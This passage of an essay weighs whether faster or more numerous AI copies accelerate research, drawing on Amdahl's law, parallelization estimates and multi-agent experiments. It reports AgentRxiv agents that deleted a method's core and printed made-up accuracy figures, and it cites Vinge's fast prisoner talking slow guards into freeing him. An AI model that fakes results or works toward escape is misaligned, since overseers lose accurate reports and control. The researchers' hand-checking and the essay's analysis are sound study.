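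The third was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model kept losing track of why it had chosen its current approach. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so testers who always started a fresh session would miss it. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6, which the bug had affected, did not.

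Processors can also make mistakes without reporting any error. Google engineers described such faults in a 2021 paper, *Cores that don't count*. Since the fault may be in one chip and not in the design, tests on one machine don't show whether another machine of the same type works. Each machine needs its own tests, repeated over time because chips wear out.

### Speed-ups that AIs find for themselves

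AIs already find some of the speed-ups that the argument depends on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose many changes to a program, then compiles and scores each version automatically. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool for further changes.

The way to check correctness depends on what AlphaEvolve changes:

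- **A circuit.** In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices. The new circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the right function. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* adds that the chip's designers validated the change. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that a circuit design from the system was part of the next generation of TPUs, though without describing the checks.
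- **A kernel.** According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, a better way of splitting up matrices made one kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A different split leaves the exact product alone, so engineers can compare the two kernels directly if they allow for rounding.
- **Encryption.** Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Its basic operations mostly use whole numbers, which don't need rounding, so a test can demand identical results.

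Some of AlphaEvolve's other successes change what the system computes. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a large model while also improving the model's quality.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that asks each new Claude model to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The company warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as speed-ups of real training.

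People fixed the goal and the checks in advance, which provides the outside judge that Guo and colleagues recommend. But passing these checks is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests, because the AI is searching for whatever gets through them. Suppose a system like AlphaEvolve tries 1,000 faulty candidates, each of which gives a wrong result on 0.1% of inputs. About 50 of them will pass 3,000 tests by luck. Some of these may be faster because they skip the work that the rare inputs need, so the search will favour them. The developers can deal with most of this problem by retesting the winner on inputs that weren't used in the search.

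### How much checking is "little"?

Conclusion A, that gains of this kind need little checking, holds up only if "little" covers the following.

| Change | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More copies on the same chips and software | Checksum for every copy, short test of every machine | A chip that fails later; differences under heavy load |
| Port to a new chip or new inference code | Thousands of recorded answers, some very long, compared token by token on the live system | Rare inputs; faults that need an unusual server state |
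| Copies on a rented service | Statistical tests with new questions, repeated regularly | A switch between tests; small losses of precision |
| New circuit | Equivalence proof | Errors in manufacture |
| New harness or thinking budget | Judgement of whether the answers are better | Everything that makes new algorithms hard to check |

Apart from the last row, none of these checks takes much computing. The most expensive of Gao and colleagues' tests cost less than a dollar. The bug-fixing AI spends an hour on each report, so a hundred copies would take 30 hours to work through 3,000 matched reports, or three hours if the new chips are ten times as fast. The check speeds up along with the AI, whereas a human judge does not. A few faults still take a fixed amount of time to appear, such as one that occurs only after a session has been idle for an hour.

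The harder part is creating the conditions under which a fault appears. Anthropic's engineers had good reason to look for such bugs and still needed a month to fix the first one. If a system handles a million requests a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of them for 30 days spoils up to 240,000 answers. Even after the owner restores the old version, the bad repairs stay in her customers' software until someone finds them.

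## What an AI gains by running faster

Suppose the checks have confirmed that the bug-fixing AI on its new chips is the same system running ten times faster. The simplest estimate is that it now repairs six faults an hour instead of 0.6. This assumes that only the AI's own thinking takes time and that the AI works as well at high speed as at low speed, but either assumption can be wrong.

### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

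In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that if an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same. Simulated people whose whole world ran faster would notice nothing unless they could see the real world, which would seem to slow down.

If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each action it takes, much as a person does when slow colleagues start to answer promptly. Its decisions can then be better informed, as long as it has enough computing power to process the information.

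An AI on faster chips is the opposite case, because only the agent speeds up. It can think longer about each observation, but it gets less new information per thought. Suppose the bug-fixing AI gets a test result every ten minutes and writes 50 tokens a second. It can write 30,000 tokens of reasoning between results, and 300,000 after a tenfold speed-up. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what an agent can do with limited information. The extra tokens help only if the earlier results contain something the AI hadn't yet worked out.

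Running faster improves an AI's answers only if the AI uses the time saved to do more computation. Some algorithms return better answers the longer they run. But an AI that has a 60% success rate and always writes the same amount of reasoning per report will finish sooner with the same success rate.

Hutter then leaves open whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is more intelligent. He favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, the answer seems to depend on whether time matters in those environments. The two programs get identical scores in a game with no clock, but in blitz chess the slower one may lose on time despite having the better position. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, where a perfect strategy is easy to find, a program that already plays perfectly can improve only its speed.

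### When a faster AI does worse

A speed-up can make an AI worse at some tasks, contrary to the argument's third step. Suppose the bug-fixing AI tries a failed connection five times before it concludes that a server is down. At its old speed, the five attempts took 50 seconds. At ten times the speed they take 5 seconds, so a server that needs 20 seconds to restart now seems to be down, and the AI gives up on a report that it used to finish.

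Comparing recorded answers would not reveal this fault, because the recorded inputs come from the slow system. The owner has to run the fast system on live tasks. The fault is usually easy to fix, because a fast AI can always wait. It never has to do worse than the slow version, as long as someone notices where the pace matters.

Speed also shortens the time people have to react. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. Half a minute for the guards is about a year for the prisoner, so he has plenty of time to think of advice for them that would incidentally set him free. A tenfold speed-up is far smaller, but an AI with a bad habit still does ten times as much damage before the next human review.

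### Yudkowsky on returns to speed

The strongest reason to value speed is that many things have to happen in order. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that time separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first, and defines time as "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain of events its serial causal depth. Extra people often can't shorten the chain, as the next section explains, but a faster mind gets through all the thinking in it sooner.

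Yudkowsky's evidence includes the chip maker Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research. It could therefore have doubled its number of researchers, with some difficulty, but it didn't. He infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to build on ones that its researchers hadn't yet made. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

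Computers can run many sequential steps in a short time. Human neurons fire about 100 times a second, so a person can do at most about 100 sequential steps in one second. A processor from 2013 could run about 10^14 in a day. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one utterance every five seconds, they would have made only about 10^12 utterances. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because a processor step is much smaller than a remark in a conversation.

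Yudkowsky considers two objections. The first capable AI might already be using most of the available computers, which would make it hard to speed up. Fast thinking may also be of little use without fast instruments. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, he writes, they would just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematics, by contrast, is limited mostly by the speed of thought.

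He thinks most research is closer to mathematics in this respect, because most laboratories close overnight so researchers can sleep, while nobody would leave a large telescope idle. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Closing overnight shows that researchers' hours are scarce, but they may spend many of those hours handling samples, which faster thinking wouldn't speed up much. Some experiments also keep running overnight.

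If instruments held a fast AI back, it would have a strong reason to invest in better ones. But building instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so Yudkowsky accepts that they could delay a takeoff. He also suggests that an AI might get around this limit if it could predict protein structures by thought alone, since molecular nanotechnology might soon follow. Software has since become very good at predicting protein structures. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, though no superintelligence has worked on it yet.

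As a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen to computing speeds once computers were doing the research. By 2013 he thought faster hardware would probably not be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and an AI to spread onto existing computers before waiting for new chips. He still thought very fast thinking would arrive at some point.

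### Amdahl's law and the cost of waiting

Amdahl's law, a formula that engineers use to predict how much a faster component speeds up a whole system, shows how much waiting matters. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share w of it goes on experiments, other people or physical processes. If the thinking becomes s times faster, the project takes w + (1 − w)/s, so the overall speed-up is

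1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If faster thinking can't shorten a fraction w = 0.2 of a project's original time, thinking ten times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times faster. No increase in thinking speed can make the project more than 5 times faster.

Suppose the bug-fixing AI spends 12 of its 60 minutes per report running the customer's tests on the customer's own computers, which don't get faster when the AI does. A tenfold speed-up cuts the other 48 minutes to 4.8, so a report takes 16.8 minutes. Working on one report at a time, the AI gets through about 3.6 an hour and repairs about 2.1 faults, instead of the six it would repair if the tests also ran ten times faster.

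The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases. Companies sell speed-ups of up to 2.5 and 14 times in 2026.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 2.5 times faster | 14 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 12.4 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Each speed-up also leaves less time for the next one to save. If waiting takes up 20% of a project's time at first, it takes up 71% once thinking is ten times faster. Halving the waiting would then save more time than any further increase in the speed of thought.

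The formula assumes that the AI does nothing while it waits. An AI with many separate bug reports can start on the next one while the tests run on the last, so it loses little time. That doesn't work when each step depends on the previous result, or when the AI is waiting for something that is always busy, like Yudkowsky's telescope. So the law constrains a single long chain of research much more than it constrains a business with a thousand unrelated customers.

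An AI may also be able to reduce w, for example by simulating an experiment or getting more out of old data. The size of this reduction varies a lot between fields and can't be inferred from chip speed.

### Whether speed can replace quality

Vinge thought that speed could not make up for a less capable mind, even without waiting. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He called a human-level mind run at high speed only weakly superhuman, and thought strong superhumanity would need a different mind. Hutter makes a similar point about animals, that speed alone doesn't explain why humans are more intelligent than dogs, or dogs more intelligent than worms.

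The physicist David Deutsch seems to hold the opposite view. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) says that all thinking is computation. Since a universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory, he concludes that humans can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". He adds that technology can equalise both.

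Deutsch and Vinge hold compatible views about speeding up a dog's mind. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch argues that animals run very sophisticated inherited programs but lack the creativity to produce explanations. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could install the program. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if a dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before being sped up. They disagree about whether any mind could surpass human minds as human minds surpass dogs'.

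Yudkowsky has a good reply to the argument from universal computers. An immortal person with endless paper could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be in the simulation. Hutter cites estimates that a brain does 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, so a person doing one operation a second would need at least 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. One reader quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, makes the related objection that limits of quantity here amount to limits of quality.

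Patel points out that some adults can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answers that they lack knowledge and cultural background, which he counts as software, and that they could acquire both. Even if he is right, this barely supports premise 4. If two minds differ in their software, running the weaker one faster closes the gap only if it uses the extra time to learn. Today's language models keep the same weights while they run, so they can learn only by writing notes for themselves or reading more text.

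For a takeoff, what a mind can do with 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much time matters more than what it could do with unlimited time. This is fairly easy to test on AIs. Researchers could give a weaker model more and more working time and room for notes, and see whether it eventually solves the problems that a stronger model solves in a normal session, using problems whose answers a program can check. If the weaker model's success rate keeps climbing, speed can replace quality, and the curve shows how much extra time is needed. If the rate levels off below the stronger model's, speed can't replace quality. These tests could not show whether anything is beyond human understanding, which Deutsch denies. A result that people could verify but still couldn't understand after years of trying would be better evidence on that.

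### How fast frontier models run in 2026

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, with input first.

| Service | Advertised speed-up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February) | Up to 2.5 times | 30 / 150 (standard: 5 / 25) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode (July) | Up to 2.5 times | 10 / 60 (standard: 5 / 30) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | Up to 2.5 times | 8 / 40 |
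| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | Up to 2.5 times | 16 / 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode (August) | Up to 14 times | Not announced with the preview |

Anthropic at first charged six times its standard rate for fast mode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI charged about twice its standard price for the same advertised speed-up, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. OpenAI's standard price fell soon afterwards to $4 and $20, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported in August.

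GPT-5.6 Sol's 14-fold speed-up comes from running on chips from the company Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, which implies a standard speed of about 54. At first, only selected customers had access. OpenAI expects that its researchers will be able to run experiments several times in a working day that they used to run overnight, but it gives no measurements. The open model Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips in May, nearly seven times as fast as on cloud services that use GPUs, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*.

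Advertised speeds are maximums. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report measurements of Opus 4.6 from the service OpenRouter. Standard mode ran at about 40 tokens a second. Fast mode began above 100 but had dropped to about 70 by May, or 1.75 times the standard speed.

The companies say the fast version is the same model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the same model running in a faster configuration, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". This is what Anthropic intends, but bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude worse without any change to its weights. Ultrafast is also a port to a very different kind of chip, so, like any port, it needs a token-by-token comparison with the original.

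Amdahl's law applies even within one answer. Anthropic's fast mode writes the answer faster but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token. If a model takes two seconds to read a long document and eight seconds to write its answer, writing 2.5 times faster cuts the total from 10 seconds to 5.2. Cerebras claims that its chips cut an hour-long task to just under nine minutes, making it nearly seven times faster. If the chips write tokens 14 times faster than the service they were compared with, about 8% of the original hour was spent on something other than writing tokens. The speed-up is the seller's own figure, and other tasks may involve much more waiting.

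People are willing to pay for speed. Xie and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis spent 80% of their AI budget in April on the fast version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of their engineers refused to switch. So for some coding work, they preferred a speed-up of around two times to one step up in quality. Vinge's thought experiment about a sped-up dog's mind involves a much larger gap in quality.

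### One fast instance or many slow ones

Running each instance faster usually means running fewer instances on the same chip. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading serves every request in a batch. A larger batch therefore produces more tokens per second in total, but each step takes longer, so every request gets its tokens more slowly.

Suppose each step takes 10 milliseconds to read the weights, plus half a millisecond for each request in the batch.

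| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 17 | 1,667 |

Reducing the number of requests a chip processes at once from 20 to one nearly doubles the speed of the remaining instance and lowers the chip's total output by more than 90%. Real chips are more complicated, but Xie and colleagues describe the same tradeoff and identify batch size as the main way to control it.

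Better hardware reduces the trade-off between speed per user and total throughput but doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues found that one of Nvidia's newer systems had 20 times the throughput of the older H100 chips at 40 tokens a second per user, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second. Cerebras went further by making a chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory, while an ordinary AI chip may have 288 gigabytes of slower memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 23 Cerebras chips just to store them, and more memory for users' conversations.

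An owner can spend the same money on one fast instance or several standard ones. In fast mode, one instance of Opus 4.6 wrote up to 2.5 times as many tokens an hour as a standard instance, at six times the price per token. At that top speed, it cost as much per hour as 15 standard instances. At the July prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, one fast instance cost as much as five standard ones. Some of the premium is profit, so running an instance faster may take less extra hardware than these prices suggest.

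Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other interactive work, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks and batch jobs. The 15 slow instances would finish 15 unrelated bug reports in an hour, while the fast one would need six hours. If there were a single report with 15 steps, each depending on the one before, the fast instance could finish it in 24 minutes, and 14 of the slow ones would be idle.

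## What an AI gains by running more copies

Copies add the most when each has its own job, such as a separate bug report. The gain stops when the jobs run out. If the owner runs a hundred copies of the bug-fixing AI but has only thirty reports waiting, seventy copies have nothing to do.

The owner could then put several copies on one report, or on a larger project such as designing a better bug-fixer. On a shared project, the tenth copy usually adds less than the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce the same blueprint twice, and the second blueprint is nearly worthless. So extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful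 pieces and combine the results.

### Duplicated work

Economists describe the loss from working in parallel with an exponent, λ. If N researchers work at once, they produce N^λ times as much as one, where λ is at most 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". A hundred copies produce 100 times as much as one if λ is 1, but only 10 times as much if λ is 0.5. At λ = 0.5, it takes 10,000 copies to produce 100 times as much as one.

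| Copies | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 32 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 1,000 | 31,623 |

The published values rest on little evidence. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, starts from an estimate of about 0.4, based on human work on a single chess program, Stockfish, which has unusually good records of effort and progress. It multiplies this by 0.35 to get 0.14, because doubling a research budget doesn't double the research labour it buys. The 0.14 applies to extra money, so the relevant value for extra copies is 0.4.

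*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 in the equation

growth rate of technology = α S^λ A^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If technology grows at a steady rate, S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Historical growth rates therefore reveal only the ratio of β to λ. For the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, the estimate is β = 3.1 if λ = 1. A λ of 3/4 with a β of about 2.3 would fit equally well (the paper uses 2.4). So the data don't favour 3/4 over 1, and the difference matters a great deal when the number of researchers jumps suddenly.

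The inputs are uncertain too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes using the number of published language-processing papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, and calls such measures very imperfect.

Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, writes that economists have barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. Estimates from human research could be too high or too low for AI. New copies start with the same weights, can start with the same notes, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. But copies tend to have the same ideas, so they may duplicate each other's work more than people do.

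A constant λ also implies, implausibly, that enough researchers could make any advance in a moment, because N^λ grows without limit however small λ is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes a ceiling that depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing work and combining the results. If the tools can put at most 1,000 copies to use, a million copies achieve no more than 1,000. Raising the ceiling requires inventing better tools.

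Coordination also takes time, and past some point extra workers slow a project down. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a team of n people who use AI agents. The time to finish is

T(n) = W/n + kn,

where W is the total work and k is the time each extra member costs the team. With W = 5,000 and k = 0.5, a team of 100 is fastest and finishes in 100 units of time. A team of 1,000 takes 505. Liang's model concerns people, but copies that all have to read one another's work face the same trade-off. The model also implies that the best team shrinks as its members become more productive, because each member has more output from the others to absorb.

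### Steps that have to come in order

Some work can be split among copies so that it takes very few steps, while other work seems to need many steps in sequence however many copies share it. Half a million copies can add up a million numbers in about 20 rounds, because each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs and halves how many are left. Rule 110, by contrast, starts with a row of black and white cells and sets the colour of each cell in the next row according to the three cells above it. Copies can share out the cells within a row, but they need one row before they can start the next. Nobody knows a general method for finding the colour of a cell a million rows down that avoids most of the million steps.

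Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) build on this distinction in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem of size n parallel if a circuit can solve it in about (log n)^k layers, for some fixed k, with a width that grows no faster than a power of n. They call all other problems inherently serial, and they put Rule 110, simulating many colliding particles, sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions in this group. They argue that progress on such problems needs more sequential steps, which extra parallel computing can't supply.

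They acknowledge several limits to this claim. It depends on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems solvable in reasonable time are inherently serial. It concerns the hardest cases, so most cases in practice may be easy to divide, and a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough. Their definition of "inherently serial" also rules out only very large speed-ups, so a thousand copies might still solve such a problem in a tenth of the time.

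A language model does a fixed number of sequential steps in a single pass, however wide it is. When it writes out its reasoning, each token can build on the ones before, so one copy that reasons for an hour can do serial work that sixty copies reasoning for a minute each may be unable to do. For such work, the owner would do better to buy speed than more copies.

Liang makes a stronger claim about research, that "insight generation is fundamentally serial, and adding more agent instances doesn't help". He argues that each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. If 10% of scientific work is serial insight and the rest divides perfectly, then by Amdahl's law ten copies would work 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred copies would work 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies could reach 10 times. But Liang assumes that insight is serial. His equations describe the human effort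 needed to direct AI agents, and he says they don't cover an AI pursuing its own goals. His simulations run the same equations, so they can't test the assumption either.

The assumption is probably too strong, because research often has several promising directions at once, and separate groups can explore them at the same time. A chain of dependent steps still sets a minimum duration, and Trammell points out that experiments have such chains too. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more computing power allows more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Liang himself expects that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could, in a few days, work through a sequence of insights that would take a person a year.

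### Copies that make the same mistakes

Extra copies can also check one another, for instance by each making an estimate and taking the average. Suppose ten copies of the bug-fixing AI each estimate how long a repair will take. Part of each copy's error is its own and part is common to all ten, such as a habit of underestimating old code. Averaging cancels the first part and leaves the second. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the variance of the average, as a share of one copy's variance, is

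ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the answers of ten copies reduces the variance to 55% of a single copy's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5%. Adding more copies never brings it below 50%. Averaging a hundred such copies therefore reduces the variance about as much as averaging two copies with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

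The same thing happens with right and wrong answers. One AI might have a 60% chance of repairing any given fault on each attempt, while another might always repair 60% of faults and never repair the rest. Both succeed 60% of the time. If all failed attempts at a fault give the same wrong repair, a majority vote among 101 copies is right about 98% of the time for the first AI and 60% for the second.

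The owner can find out which case she is closer to by running two copies on reports whose correct repairs she already knows. Each copy fails on 40% of reports, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If both fail on 25% instead, the correlation is (0.25 − 0.16)/0.24 = 0.375, where 0.24 is the variance of a single result (0.6 × 0.4).

The best-known measurements of correlated errors in language models compare different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance on questions with four options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them with different designs.

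Copies of one model should be even more alike. When Thinking Machines Lab collected a thousand answers without random sampling, they all began the same way. Random sampling makes answers vary, but probably more in their wording than in their mistakes. Trammell writes that the biases of today's AI instances are highly correlated, but he gives no measurement.

### What groups of copies have achieved

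*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 setups, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams got the same total computing budget as the single agent, so the experiment measured the effect of organising copies without any increase in total compute.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse. The best result came on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time. A team succeeded 63.1% of the time when a coordinator gave agents separate topics, such as regulatory news and company filings, and combined their findings. The worst result came on PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while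 agents that worked separately and had their outputs simply joined at the end succeeded 17.0% of the time.

One PlanCraft task, making a stone wall, shows what went wrong. The single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In the team, a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes no time, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages used up much of the budget for reasoning.

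Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The bug-fixing AI's 60% success rate would be above this threshold, so a team on each report might well repair fewer faults than one instance with the same budget. The threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on setups they held out when fitting it, and the two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per setup.

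The paper also reports that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produce, not the increase in wrong answers. Averaged over all six benchmarks, agents working separately failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figure no longer predicted performance once the researchers accounted for other features of a team.

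Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tested something closer to research. An automated laboratory of several AI agents, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to find better ways of prompting a weaker model to solve 500 mathematics problems. It wrote up each attempt as a paper and could read its earlier papers. The weaker model scored 70.2% at the start and 78.2% with the best method found after 40 papers, at a cost of $92.0. The researchers then ran three identical laboratories at once and let them read one another's papers. Together they wrote 120 papers for $279.6, and their best method scored 79.8%.

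Spending three times as much money raised the score by 1.6 percentage points, or eight more problems out of 500. Even that comparison favours the group, because it sets the best of three laboratories against a single run, and luck plays a larger part in picking the best of 120 methods on the same 500 problems than in picking the best of 40. Three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, while the three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7%.

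The group looked much better on speed, reaching 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers from each laboratory, the three laboratories got there about 3.3 times as fast, which suggests that λ was at least 1. But if output is measured by the final improvement, 9.6 points against 8.0, λ is about 0.17. The two estimates differ so much because the score was getting harder to raise, which is not evidence of duplication. λ describes the rate of progress, so the first estimate is closer to what it means, but it comes from a single milestone in a noisy experiment.

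Trammell suggests a better test, in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. This could show the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026, describes a larger project. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for about $20,000. Each copy claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, so that no other copy would work on it. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix.

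Running more copies stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one huge task. Every copy hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen copies were no better than one. The researcher in charge, Nicholas Carlini, solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for a random remainder, so that different copies met different faults. This changed the division of work but not the model's weights. But the solution relied on an existing compiler that already produced correct results, and a group working on something new has no equivalent.

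More copies can lower accuracy even on simple questions. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model discuss each exam question for three rounds, after which the first copy gave the final answer. Groups of small models never reliably beat one copy. With larger models, accuracy often rose and then fell as the group grew. On abstract algebra, one larger model scored 60.8% with two copies, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight.

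This test added filler to keep the total length of text the same for every group size, so longer conversations can't explain the fall. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times. Four copies gave 37 correct answers out of 51, against 31 with two copies and 33 with eight, so a few lucky answers could have produced the peak. The models are also from 2024. The larger of the two Llama models provides stronger evidence of harm, as it lost about 27 points on logical reasoning between one copy and eight.

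### Whether identical copies explore enough

Even if a group avoids these failures, all of its members may overlook the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If a model has a 0.1% chance of thinking of the right approach on each independent attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand copies thinks of it. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, a thousand copies have only a 0.1% chance.

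Copies don't have to start from the same place. The owner can give them different prompts, roles or background reading, and can let them sample at random. The weights stay the same, but a new starting point can make a rare idea much more likely. There is some evidence for this. Schmidgall and Moor's three laboratories had identical settings but developed different prompting methods, though they sometimes tried the same idea at the same time. The researchers judged that some of the best methods had new elements but were mostly variations on existing ones.

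Giving copies different roles seems to help less than one might hope. Li, Gu and colleagues gave each copy its own personality, expertise and beliefs, all written by the same model. When they removed these, accuracy and consistency changed, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the group grew. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, a 2026 paper, reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens. So some of the benefit of a team with roles may come from the instructions rather than from having several copies.

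Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to use fine-tuning and continual learning to make AI teams more varied than human ones. That would address the problem more directly, but it would give each copy new weights, so the owner would have to check every variant for competence risk and goal risk, as after any retraining.

### Competence risk in a group

Step 3 of the argument, that more copies can't make the AI worse at any task, is true when the copies work on separate tasks but not when they work as a group. PlanCraft teams succeeded much less often than an agent working alone, even though every agent had the same weights.

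Running more copies can also spread one copy's mistakes to the others. Some papers from Schmidgall and Moor's experiment reported results that didn't match what the system had run. In some cases, the system had deleted the central part of a method to get rid of an error, or had written code that printed realistic but randomly generated accuracy figures. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and outputs by hand before they reported any score. Without that check, the other laboratories could have spent their budgets building on false results.

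Agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right. Li, Gu and colleagues found that large groups sometimes became more consistent because they were consistently wrong, a pattern the researchers call "pseudo-stability".

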